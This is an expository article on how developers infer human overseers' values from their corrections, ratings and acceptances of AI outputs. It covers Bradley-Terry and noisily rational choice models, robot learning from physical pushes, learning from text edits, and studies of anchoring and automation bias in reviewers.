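# Inferring what human overseers value from their corrections of AI outputs

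## What is a correction usually taken to mean?

Developers of AI systems often cannot write down in code what makes an output good, so they learn it from people. These people, called overseers, review AI outputs and accept, correct, rate or choose between them. Developers use records of these actions to train a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It relies on inferring what overseers value from what they do. That inference can be wrong because an overseer's actions also reflect what they already believed, how much they trust the AI, how much work a correction takes and ordinary human biases.

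Suppose an AI that grades essays proposes a score of 80 out of 100, and the overseer changes it to 70. The overseer may think the essay deserves 70. They may think it deserves 60, but seeing the 80 pulled their answer upward. On their own they might have given it 60, but they consider the AI a good grader and deliberately moved halfway towards its score. Or they may have meant to go lower but stopped at 70 to save effort, since a bigger change would have required a written justification. The log records the same change from 80 to 70 in all four cases, so it gives a developer no reason to favor the first explanation and conclude that the overseer values the essay at 70.

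### The forms that feedback takes

An edit to a text leaves the richest record of any common kind of feedback, because it preserves the request, the AI's response, and the user's final version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from this record. The first trains the AI to imitate the edited version. The second takes the edit to mean that the user prefers the new version to the old one. The third uses the amount the user changed as a measure of how bad the response was, assuming that worse responses need more editing.

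For the essay score, imitation gives a target of 70, the preference reading gives "70 is better than 80", and the cost reading gives an error of ten points. Only the preference reading holds under all four explanations, but it is also the least informative, because it leaves open whether 60 would have been even better.

Misra and colleagues also measured how much the choice of reading matters, using a language model to play the user. A "strong" user edited each text to satisfy a whole list of hidden preferences, while a "weak" user had the same list but acted on only some of it each time. The researchers trained an assistant on one user's edits, then measured how much editing its new outputs needed from a strong user, as a share of their length. On a summarization task, the untrained assistant scored about 0.95. Imitating the strong user's edits cut that to 0.54, but imitating the weak user's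 edits left it at 0.93, even though both users wanted the same summaries. The preference reading coped better with the weak user (0.83) but did worse than no training with the strong one (1.08). Training on both readings reduced these figures to 0.36 and 0.21. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often real people stop editing early, but it does measure the harm of ignoring it when they do.

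A replaced label is a coarser correction. When a reviewer changes "spam" to "not spam", we can tell that they disagreed with the AI, but not how close the call was. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a taxonomy of feedback, classes corrections as relative because the overseer makes them in direct reference to an output they have already seen.

Overseers can also judge outputs, through ratings or pairwise choices, instead of repairing them. A rating is a number given to one output, often from 1 to 5. In a pairwise choice, the overseer picks the better of two outputs, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. Many interfaces also let the overseer record how much better the chosen output is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale,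 from Anthropic's early work, that allows no ties. Developers commonly discard this detail and keep only the winner. Lambert points out that the winner need not be a good answer, since it only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

When a user reads an output and leaves it unchanged, the lack of edits can be taken as approval. Misra and colleagues call this an "empty edit" and give it a cost of zero. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) built the same reading into its simulated user, which was programmed to make no edits if a draft met its preferences. With real users, acceptance is a less reliable sign of approval. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which software developers readily accepted AI suggestions at first but in the end kept only 52% of them. A system that logged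 each acceptance as approval would often have been wrong.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes all of these forms as a choice from a set of options, in which the overseer tends to pick the one that best serves their aims. In a comparison, the set is the two outputs shown. In a correction, it is every change the person could have made. For someone watching a robot, the set includes switching it off, so leaving it on is also evidence of what they value. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a rating the same way, as the choice of a number from a range. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes the full set of options when it is implicit. The developer has to guess it, and a wrong guess can distort the conclusion.

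### How a reward model learns from choices

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that pairwise choices were enough to train fairly complex behaviour. Their overseers were contractors who watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. The researchers treated reward as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that has to be inferred from the judgments it is supposed to explain.

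The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every output a score r and sets the probability that an overseer chooses output A over output B at

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that overseers will choose A about 73 times in 100. With equal scores the prediction is 50 in 100, and with a difference of 3 it is about 95. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the difference affects the prediction, so a reward model's score has no meaning on its own. Scores of 102 and 101, for example, give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

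Training uses the same formula to infer scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the overseer picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. When they pick B, training adjusts the model to narrow the gap between the two scores. After many choices, the scores settle where the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. If 73 of 100 overseers choose A, the fitted gap is about 1.

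This way of fitting scores assumes that each output has a stable underlying value and that each choice is a noisy reading of it, much as a bathroom scale gives a slightly different weight each time. Such noise does little harm because it falls on both sides of the value and averages out with enough readings. Christiano and colleagues allowed for slightly more noise by assuming that overseers answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the probability the model can assign to any choice at 95%.

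Collecting more labels does not correct an influence that always pushes the same way. Suppose two answers are equally good, but overseers choose the more confident-sounding one 73 times in 100 because they have no time to check the facts. The fitted gap is again about 1, although the true gap is 0. Ten thousand more labels from the same overseers would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 0.

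People who work with the model do not take it literally. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation to a more complex process. The classic justification for putting a person's preferences on a single scale is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It requires preferences to satisfy certain axioms, such as that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, where preferences drift while people are labelling and change with the framing of the question.

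Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, split the assumption into three parts: the overseer has a preference, the labelling task captures it, and pooling many overseers recovers the true signal. They accept that this works tolerably well when all the overseers understand the question the same way, already have a view and can express it through the interface, as when one answer is plainly better than the other. They doubt it works for judgments about harm or political neutrality. In two datasets, they found inconsistency that leaned in one direction, which averaging does not remove.

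### Bayes' rule and what a cognitive model adds

Bayesian inference is the standard tool for reasoning from an observed action back to its cause. It needs a prior, which is how probable each cause seemed before the observation, and a likelihood, which is how probable the action would be under each cause. The two are multiplied for each cause, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is how probable each cause is after the observation. Jeon and colleagues infer reward functions this way, using a prior over the possible functions and a likelihood in which people choose better options more often, with one parameter for how reliably they do so.

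Say an AI drafts an email and the user sends it unchanged. Before that, the developer thought the user was equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied with the draft. Satisfied users leave a draft alone 95% of the time, and the developer assumes that dissatisfied users do so 20% of the time. The posterior probability that this user was satisfied is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

Now suppose the user was in a hurry and had come to rely on the assistant, so that even a dissatisfied user would have sent the draft unchanged 70% of the time. The probability that a user who sent the draft unchanged was satisfied is now 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or 58%, barely above the developer's prior of 50%. Only the likelihood has changed. An edit would have been more reliable evidence, making dissatisfaction 94% probable on the first set of assumptions and 86% on the second, because satisfied users rarely edit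 in either case. A hurried user's edit may still be a poor guide to how much they disliked the draft.

A cognitive model, which describes mathematically how a person's beliefs, aims and limits produce their behaviour, can supply the likelihood. The plain likelihood in RLHF makes the choice depend on value and random error. A cognitive model makes it depend on value together with, for example, the person's trust in the AI, their opinion before they saw the output and the effort a change would take. The equation can then represent pressures on the overseer separately, so their effects are not mistaken for approval. But whoever fits the model must also estimate trust and effort, often from the same clicks and edits, and many combinations of value, trust and effort may fit that data equally well.

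The single reliability parameter that Jeon and colleagues use can't produce an estimate of 60 on its own. Lowering it treats the overseer as more erratic, which makes the 70 in the essay case weaker evidence of their opinion. But unless the prior favours some other number, the best estimate of that opinion stays at about 70. To arrive at 60, the model must include some reason for the overseer's answers to lean towards 80.

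### Values, beliefs, trust and biases

An overseer's values are what they count as better or worse, and their beliefs are what they take to be true. Two overseers with the same values can make opposite corrections because they believe different things. For example, both may want an accurate summary, but one of them misremembers the article.

Trust is a belief about how reliable the AI is, and acting on it can be sensible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that rely on security software, uses the standard from research on human operators that trust should match the aid's actual reliability. If the essay grader and the overseer are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the average of the overseer's 60 and the grader's 80 is a better estimate than either score. An overseer who defers in this way has made no mistake, and 70 is their honest final opinion, even though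 they would have given the essay 60 on their own reading.

Biases are departures from what a person's own information and aims would support. Anchoring occurs when a value seen first influences a later judgment more than the information in that value warrants. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough.

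These labels overlap more than the definitions suggest. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* summarizes one prominent account of anchoring, in which people start from the value they have seen and adjust until they reach a plausible answer, usually stopping too soon. Adjustment takes mental effort, and people whose mental resources are depleted adjust less. On this account, the overseer whom the 80 pulled upward and the overseer who stopped to save effort may be the same person. Automation bias overlaps with both effort and trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

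Anchoring and confirmation bias are just as hard to separate in practice. Even an irrelevant number can act as an anchor, whereas confirmation bias requires a hypothesis. A proposed score of 80 could raise the overseer's own score directly, or it could suggest that the essay is good and lead them to look for its strengths. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, criticize an experiment on doctors for this ambiguity. A diagnosis suggested by the patient changed the doctors' conclusions, but the experimenters had not recorded what the doctors suspected beforehand, so the result fits both biases.

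Measuring automation bias also requires knowing the person's judgment before they saw the system's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a measure that counts the cases in which a person starts with a correct judgment and drops it for the system's wrong one. The essay log doesn't record what the overseer thought before seeing the 80. Their first recorded opinion, the 70, came afterward.

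## How does a correction become evidence about what someone wants?

To learn from a correction, we need to know how probable it would have been if the person had wanted something else. Most researchers who infer values from behaviour get these probabilities from the noisily rational choice model, in which people usually pick the best option and make bad mistakes much less often than small ones. Jeon and colleagues write the probability of choosing an option c as

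P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / the sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all the options.

Here r is the value of an option to the person, and exp is the exponential function, so the probability of choosing an option rises steeply with its value. The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

Suppose the overseer who thinks the essay deserves 60 assigns a value of 2 to entering 60, 1 to entering 70 and 0 to leaving the AI's 80. With β = 1, the three exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 11.1. Dividing each exponential by this total gives a 67% probability that the overseer enters 60, 24% that they enter 70 and 9% that they leave the 80. With β = 2, the probability of entering 60 rises to 87%.

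When there are only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(β × r(A)) turns it into sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B))). With β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model trained on preference labels and a robot that learns from being pushed can therefore rest on the same assumption about people, applied to different sets of options.

How much a developer can learn from an overseer's score depends on which scores were options. Suppose the developer thinks the overseer is equally likely to believe the essay deserves 60, with the values above, or 70, with 70 worth 2 and both 60 and 80 worth 1. The overseer enters 70. If all three scores were options, that entry had a probability of 24% under the first belief and 58% under the second, so the developer should be 70% confident in the second. If the overseer was only choosing between 70 and 80, the entry had a probability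 of 73% under both beliefs, so the developer learns nothing about which is right. Jeon and colleagues call the first kind of feedback a correction and the second an improvement.

Many options have no value in themselves, so the developer also has to decide what each one stands for. Jeon and colleagues interpret switching a robot off as a preference for the robot staying where it is over finishing what it was doing. Punishment is harder to interpret because experiments have found that people reward and punish relative to what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues treat it as a preference for the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour they saw. On this reading, two people with the same values can rate the same output differently because one of them expected more. Jeon and colleagues also treat the type of feedback as a choice. If someone switches a robot off when they could have nudged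 it, that suggests a nudge would not have been enough.

### From a push to an objective

Roboticists have worked out this inference in detail for physical corrections. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee too high above a table until a person pushes it down. Losey and colleagues treat the push as evidence about the person's objective, which they represent as weights on features of the motion, such as the cup's height and angle. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way but then returns to its planned path, and the person has to push again.

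The robot first turns the push into a path. A push moves the arm at one point only, so the robot bends the rest of its planned path smoothly to fit and takes the result as the path the person intended. It then needs a likelihood. The researchers assume that people choose the intended path noisily rationally, trading their objective against the effort of changing the robot's motion:

P(intended path) is proportional to exp(value of the path − λ × (size of the change)²),

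where λ sets how much effort counts. Last comes the update. A full Bayesian calculation would track the probability of every possible set of weights, which takes too long while the arm is moving, so the robot tracks only the most probable set. The rule becomes

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the intended path − features of the planned path),

where α sets the size of the step. If the push raises a feature for closeness to the table by 0.4 and α is 0.5, the weight on closeness goes up by 0.2. The robot then plans a new path with these weights and keeps the cup low for the rest of the trip. In a study with ten people, this robot needed less force and less of the participants' time than one with a conventional controller. The researchers had chosen the objective themselves and shown participants the motion they wanted, so the study tested whether a robot could recover an objective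 that people were told to teach.

The likelihood includes effort but the update rule does not, because the approximation that makes the rule fast removes effort's influence on the weights. For example, suppose a person gains θ for each centimetre they move the arm and loses λ times the square of the distance to effort. Their best push is θ / (2λ) centimetres, so a push of 5 centimetres implies that θ is 10 if λ is 1, and 20 if λ is 2. A given push implies a stronger preference when the arm is harder to move, but the fast rule makes the same update in both cases.

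A person pushing a cup downward may also tilt it by accident. If the tilt feature changes by 0.1, the rule above raises its weight by 0.05, and the robot starts tilting the cup. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues tried updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. They simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it. When the robot updated every weight, it learned to move closer to the person, who then had to undo the mistake. The person made corrections in an average of 5.24 time steps under this rule, compared with 3.56 when the robot updated one weight at a time. With a simulated person who corrected perfectly, the two rules did equally well.

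The results with twelve real people were more mixed. Updating one weight at a time caused fewer updates in the wrong direction. When both the height and the angle of the cup needed fixing, the robot finished closer to the right objective. When only the height was wrong, it kept the angle better but learned the height less well. Participants used about the same force and time with either rule. Updating one weight at a time depends on the intended change being bigger than the accidental one, so someone who always pulled the cup towards themselves more than they lowered it would teach the wrong feature every time.

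Both rules treat each push as a separate event, which causes trouble when a person can't fix everything at once. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table, and participants could push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm towards the right side squeezed or stretched the bag, and moving the second restored its shape. Taken alone, the first push looks like evidence that the person doesn't care about the bag.

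Li and colleagues score the series of pushes as a whole. They add up the value of the path after each push, giving later paths more weight, and subtract the total effort. For each candidate objective, they compare this score with the best one the person could have achieved. An objective becomes implausible if someone who held it could have done much better with the same number of pushes. With nine participants and three candidate objectives, this method identified the right objective 82% of the time. Treating the pushes separately gave 31%, about the same as guessing, and looking only at the final path gave 53%. In a simpler simulated task with a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole series, because participants could fix nearly everything.

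These methods require a list of features in advance. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) avoids this by training a neural network to score a person's input above slightly altered versions of it. This lets a single reward model learn from all three kinds of feedback. The method assumes that the person kept correcting until no nearby alternative was better. If an overseer changed the essay grader's score to 70, the method would learn to score 70 above both 65 and 75, even if the overseer preferred 65 but stopped at 70 to save effort.

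A correction can be ambiguous because it changes several things at once. Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup next to the laptop, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and the person might have wanted any of these changes. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a method called FERRET that reduces this ambiguity. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the objects can explain the edit.

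Ngui and colleagues compared corrections to a robot's motion with edits to the scene around it, using a laptop that the robot had to avoid and a cup that it could ignore. None of their models learned from the motion corrections that the laptop was the problem. When the edits moved the laptop, a model that represents each object's position relative to the robot's hand came close to the true preference. Two models with more flexible representations of the scene marked too wide an area as forbidden, and an earlier method failed to connect the preference to the laptop at all. The researchers made all the edits themselves and have yet to run a user study, so their results show what a robot can learn from clean edits. People rearranging a real scene may move several things at once, which would bring back some of the ambiguity about which object matters.

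### Learning from edits to text

A robot's designer can list features such as height and angle, but it's harder to list everything a writer might care about. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao and colleagues had a language model describe preferences in words instead. Their task, PRELUDE, has an assistant summarize documents or write emails over 200 rounds. The user has a hidden preference for each type of document, such as brief bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. The assistant isn't told the document's type. The user edits each draft, and the assistant's penalty is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the user inserts, deletes or replaces.

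The CIPHER algorithm keeps a list of earlier documents with the preference it inferred for each. When a new document arrives, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their preferences into one description and adds that to the assistant's instructions. If the user then edits heavily, CIPHER uses the language model to infer a preference that would explain the changes, and stores it. If the user changes little or nothing, it stores the description it had just used, as though the user had confirmed it. So when a user is too tired to edit, CIPHER can store a wrong guess and may retrieve it for later documents.

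In tests where GPT-4 played the user, CIPHER reduced the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit 20 outputs from CIPHER and from an assistant that knew the true preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's outputs unchanged, compared with 77% of the other assistant's. These people were following preferences the researchers gave them, so their edits don't show how well CIPHER would infer a person's own preferences.

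Fewer edits did not always mean better inference. The researchers checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the true one than to those for other types of document. On the email task, the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing passed this check only 36% of the time, compared with 44% to 49% for the three other versions and 25% for guessing. Each version was run only three times, but the result suggests that an assistant can save its user work without identifying what they want.

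Some of the hidden preferences were also poor targets. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) points out that a few, such as "skillful foreshadowing", were too unclear to affect the text much, and that "clear" describes how language models write anyway. Variants of "brief" appeared in four of the five preference sets for summaries, so an assistant could do fairly well by learning to keep everything short.

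*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested a simplified version of the task with both a simulated user and real people. With GPT-4o as the user, after a single example, two methods of learning from edits beat an assistant that didn't learn. With 30 people, one method brought no significant improvement over time. The other method did, but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to be cutting sentences without rewriting much. The researchers attributed this to fatigue and concluded that neither method had helped. GPT-4o's edits were more consistent and more extreme than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer, so success with a simulated user is weak evidence of success with people. Both methods were simpler than CIPHER and the groups were small, so the study doesn't show that CIPHER fails with real users.

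The participants also rated each summary from 0 to 100 before editing it, which makes it possible to check whether worse outputs get more edits. The correlation between their ratings and the amount they changed was −0.32, where −1 would be a perfect match. The amount of editing was therefore a poor measure of how unsuitable they found a summary.

People's habit of cutting text can also bias the preferences inferred from their edits. Misra and colleagues set out a condition under which edits follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under this condition, if an ideal assistant would write version B three times as often as version A, the user must be three times as likely to edit A into B as B into A. Effort cancels out of this ratio if it is the same in both directions, but deleting a sentence is easier than writing one. Suppose a user likes a long and a short version equally, and the AI produces each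 equally often. If the user shortens the long one 20% of the time and extends the short one 5% of the time, 80% of the recorded edits favour the short version. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these edits would score the short version 1.4 points higher, although the user has no preference.

Another approach is to show people what the system has inferred and let them correct that. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) describe a person's inferred preferences in plain language that the person can edit. They tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 picking movies. In both experiments, including people's edits improved predictions of choices that the model had not seen. Because people edit the description of the preference itself, there is less need to guess why they made a change. They still have to know their own preferences and notice when the description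 is wrong.

### What silence means

The noisily rational model also covers an overseer who leaves an output alone. They can correct it, which brings a gain but costs effort, or do nothing. With β = 1, the probability of a correction is

P(correct) = sigmoid(gain − effort).

If the gain is 1 and correcting takes no effort, the overseer corrects 73% of the time. If the effort rises to 2, they correct 27% of the time, although they want the change just as much. A developer who assumed that correcting took no effort would conclude that the gain was −1, meaning that the overseer preferred the AI's version. Even a developer who knew about effort could infer only the gain minus the effort, because a gain of 1 with an effort of 2 predicts the same behaviour as a gain of 3 with an effort of 4. In the experiment with 2,784 people, real overseers did correct less when it took more work.

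Effort also changes which problems reach the log:

| Gain from correcting | Corrected when effort is 0 | Corrected when effort is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no real problem) | 50% | 12% |
| 1 (small problem) | 73% | 27% |
| 4 (serious problem) | 98% | 88% |

When corrections take no effort, overseers fix serious problems 1.3 times as often as small ones. When the effort is 2, the ratio rises to 3.3. A developer who read the log literally would underestimate how much overseers mind small problems. The extra effort helps, though, by screening out most of the corrections that overseers make for no good reason.

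This formula assumes that the overseer has looked at the output and knows what a correction would gain, but often they have not looked. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving an AI agent more autonomy on a task when people correct a low and falling share of its outputs, provided a person also approves. The paper acknowledges that a low share can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. If an agent makes mistakes in 20% of its outputs, and a reviewer who catches every mistake in the outputs they check goes from checking all of them to checking one in four, the correction rate falls from 20% to 5%. It would fall by the same amount if the reviewer had kept checking everything and the agent's error rate had dropped to 5%. An inattentive reviewer would also weaken one of the proposal's safeguards, which takes autonomy away when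 corrections become frequent.

Weber and Taneja, who work at a company building such a system, recommend periodic seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. In this example, the careful reviewer would catch all the planted errors, and the other would catch about a quarter. That would distinguish the two cases, as long as the reviewer can't tell which outputs are tests.

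Whether someone steps in also depends on trust, meaning how likely they think the AI's proposal is to be sound. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse operator whose robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The operator values a safe grab at +430, a dangerous one at −840, and stopping the robot at 0. The robot's sensors have detected a broken shelf bracket, but the operator can't see the readings and puts the chance of danger at 30%. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49, so the operator lets the robot proceed, and the stack is likely to fall.

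The operator would step in only if they put the chance of danger above 34%. At 36%, the expected value of the grab is −27, so the operator would stop the robot even though their values hadn't changed. Someone who saw both decisions and assumed that the operator's trust had stayed the same would wrongly conclude that the operator now cared more about accidents.

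## How far do AI suggestions shift the judgment of the people who review them?

To know how far a suggestion moved someone, we need to know what they thought before they saw it. Psychologists who study advice therefore ask people for an estimate, show them the advice and ask again. They summarize the change as the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

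weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the overseer of the essay grader would have given 60 on their own but enters 70 after seeing the AI's 80, the weight is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its score. If they react against the AI and enter 50, the weight is −0.5. The weight is undefined when their first estimate equals the AI's score, because the formula then divides by zero.

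A developer who knew the weight, w, could work backwards from a correction to the overseer's own judgment:

own judgment = (final estimate − w × advice) / (1 − w).

For the essay, a weight of 0.5 gives 60, a weight of 0.3 gives 66, and a weight of 0.7 gives 47. The answer depends heavily on the weight, which the log does not contain. Published averages are only a rough guide. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites earlier research showing that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. The average weight was about 0.45 in a study of advice from algorithms and 0.54 among family doctors using an AI to assess cancer risk.

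A high weight is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the errors of the person and the AI are unrelated and neither tends to score too high or too low. The most accurate way to combine their estimates is then to give the advice a weight of

(person's typical error)² / ((person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²).

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the ideal weight on the AI's suggestion is 0.5. If the person is typically off by 10 points and the AI by 5, it is 10² / (10² + 5²), or 0.8, so someone who moved only halfway toward the suggestion would be relying on the AI too little.

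The pathology study measured the weight that 28 experts gave to a real AI system. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with the AI's estimate on screen. The average weight was 0.51, calculated with a version of the formula that ignores the direction of each change and so always gives a result between 0 and 1. The AI made the experts more accurate overall. When they were not under time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

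The results looked worse at 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, the AI led an expert from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side, while it did the reverse only 29 times.

The average of 0.51 may overstate the AI's influence, because this version of the formula counts any change as partial agreement. The overseer who reacted against the 80 by entering 50 would score 0.25. Experts may also have changed some estimates because they looked again. Suppose an image contains 40% tumour cells, an expert first says 30, and the AI says 42. If the expert ignores the AI, looks again and says 40, even the original formula gives a weight of 0.83. The experts always had the AI's help when making their second estimates, so there is no way to tell how much they would have changed their answers without it.

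The same problem affects a more encouraging result. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much the AI's figure contributed to the final one. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference may mean that the experts were good at recognizing bad advice, or it may arise because a second look tends to improve a poor first estimate, which would bring it closer to a good AI estimate.

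### Shifts in corrections and labels

Many review tasks ask people only to accept or reject a suggestion, so researchers can't measure how far it shifted their judgment. Researchers can still compare groups that review under different conditions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias in the Loop*, in the experiment where 2,784 people made fewer corrections when correcting took more work. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Each table had a figure above it for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI", and the participant said whether the figure was correct. The researchers chose the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

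Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Some participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while others only had to reject it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a small bonus for accuracy. They scored everyone on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

Participants who had to supply a replacement rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. The paper's abstract mentions only the missed errors. These participants' overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but accuracy did not differ after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. The extra work changed which mistakes people made more than how many, as the noisily rational model predicts when corrections take effort.

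Participants' attitudes to AI mattered too. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. Sceptics rejected more correct figures, but this reduces accuracy only slightly when most of the figures are wrong.

If the AI were more reliable, sceptical reviewers could do worse than trusting ones. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct figures, while a trusting reviewer catches 60% and wrongly rejects 20%. On Beck and colleagues' seven figures, the sceptic would be right 70% of the time and the trusting reviewer 69%. If only 5% of the figures were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 70% of the time, but the trusting reviewer would be right 79% of the time.

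Some corrections were mistakes. One of the AI's figures was correct, but participants could recognize this only if they knew that emissions from purchased electricity can be counted in two ways. Only 21% accepted the figure. A system trained on the responses of the other 79% would have learned to replace a correct answer.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how much the suggestions changed people's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom worked without suggestions while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

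Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance. Agreement rose because the annotators had all seen the same suggestions, so it doesn't show that the labels were more reliable, though developers often treat agreement as a sign of reliability.

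Majority voting can make a moderate influence on each annotator look much larger. If five annotators each independently have a 45% chance of choosing a suggested label, a majority will choose it 41% of the time. If each annotator's chance rises to 70%, a majority will choose it 84% of the time. This only roughly describes the experiment, because real labels vary in how obvious they are.

The suggestions also changed what someone would conclude from the data. When annotators worked alone, they applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, making it the rarest of the personal reasons for getting vaccinated. With suggestions, they applied it to 19, which tied it for second most common.

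The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when a model finds more of the right labels and falls when it adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels from people working alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When the researchers repeated the test with a second model, Llama, and its own suggestions, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

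It's harder to say whether the labels got worse, because annotators working alone often disagreed with each other, and the suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions and worked no faster. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either did with the unassisted annotators, which suggests that the models applied the themes similarly to each other but differently from people. An evaluation that uses assisted labels as the standard can't reveal this difference, because the suggestions have already shifted those labels towards the model's.

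### Why people stop adjusting

One explanation for anchoring is that thinking takes time, and people stop when further thought is no longer worth it. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (Wesslen, Markant and colleagues, 2020) summarizes this "resource-rational" account from work by Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and others. In this account, people start from the anchor and try other values one at a time, tending to move towards more plausible ones. The best strategy is to stop when the likely gain in accuracy from the next step no longer justifies the time it would take.

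Suppose the overseer starts at the AI's 80 and would reach 60 with unlimited thought. Each round of thinking halves the remaining distance, moving them to 70, then 65, then 62.5, so the rounds reduce their error by 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If another round is worth the effort only when it removes at least 8 points of error, they stop at 70, because the second round would remove only 5. If the threshold is 4 points, they go on to 65. The score they enter therefore depends on how busy they are, even when their opinion of the essay is the same.

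The account predicts that anchoring weakens when the penalty for taking time is low or the penalty for mistakes is high. Lieder and colleagues tested this by asking people to estimate when a bus would arrive, with different penalties for taking time and for being wrong. Anchoring varied with these penalties as predicted, and rewarding accuracy reduced it. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no such effect, but it was only £0.75 and went only to the most accurate tenth of participants. The task may also have been too hard for extra effort to help much.

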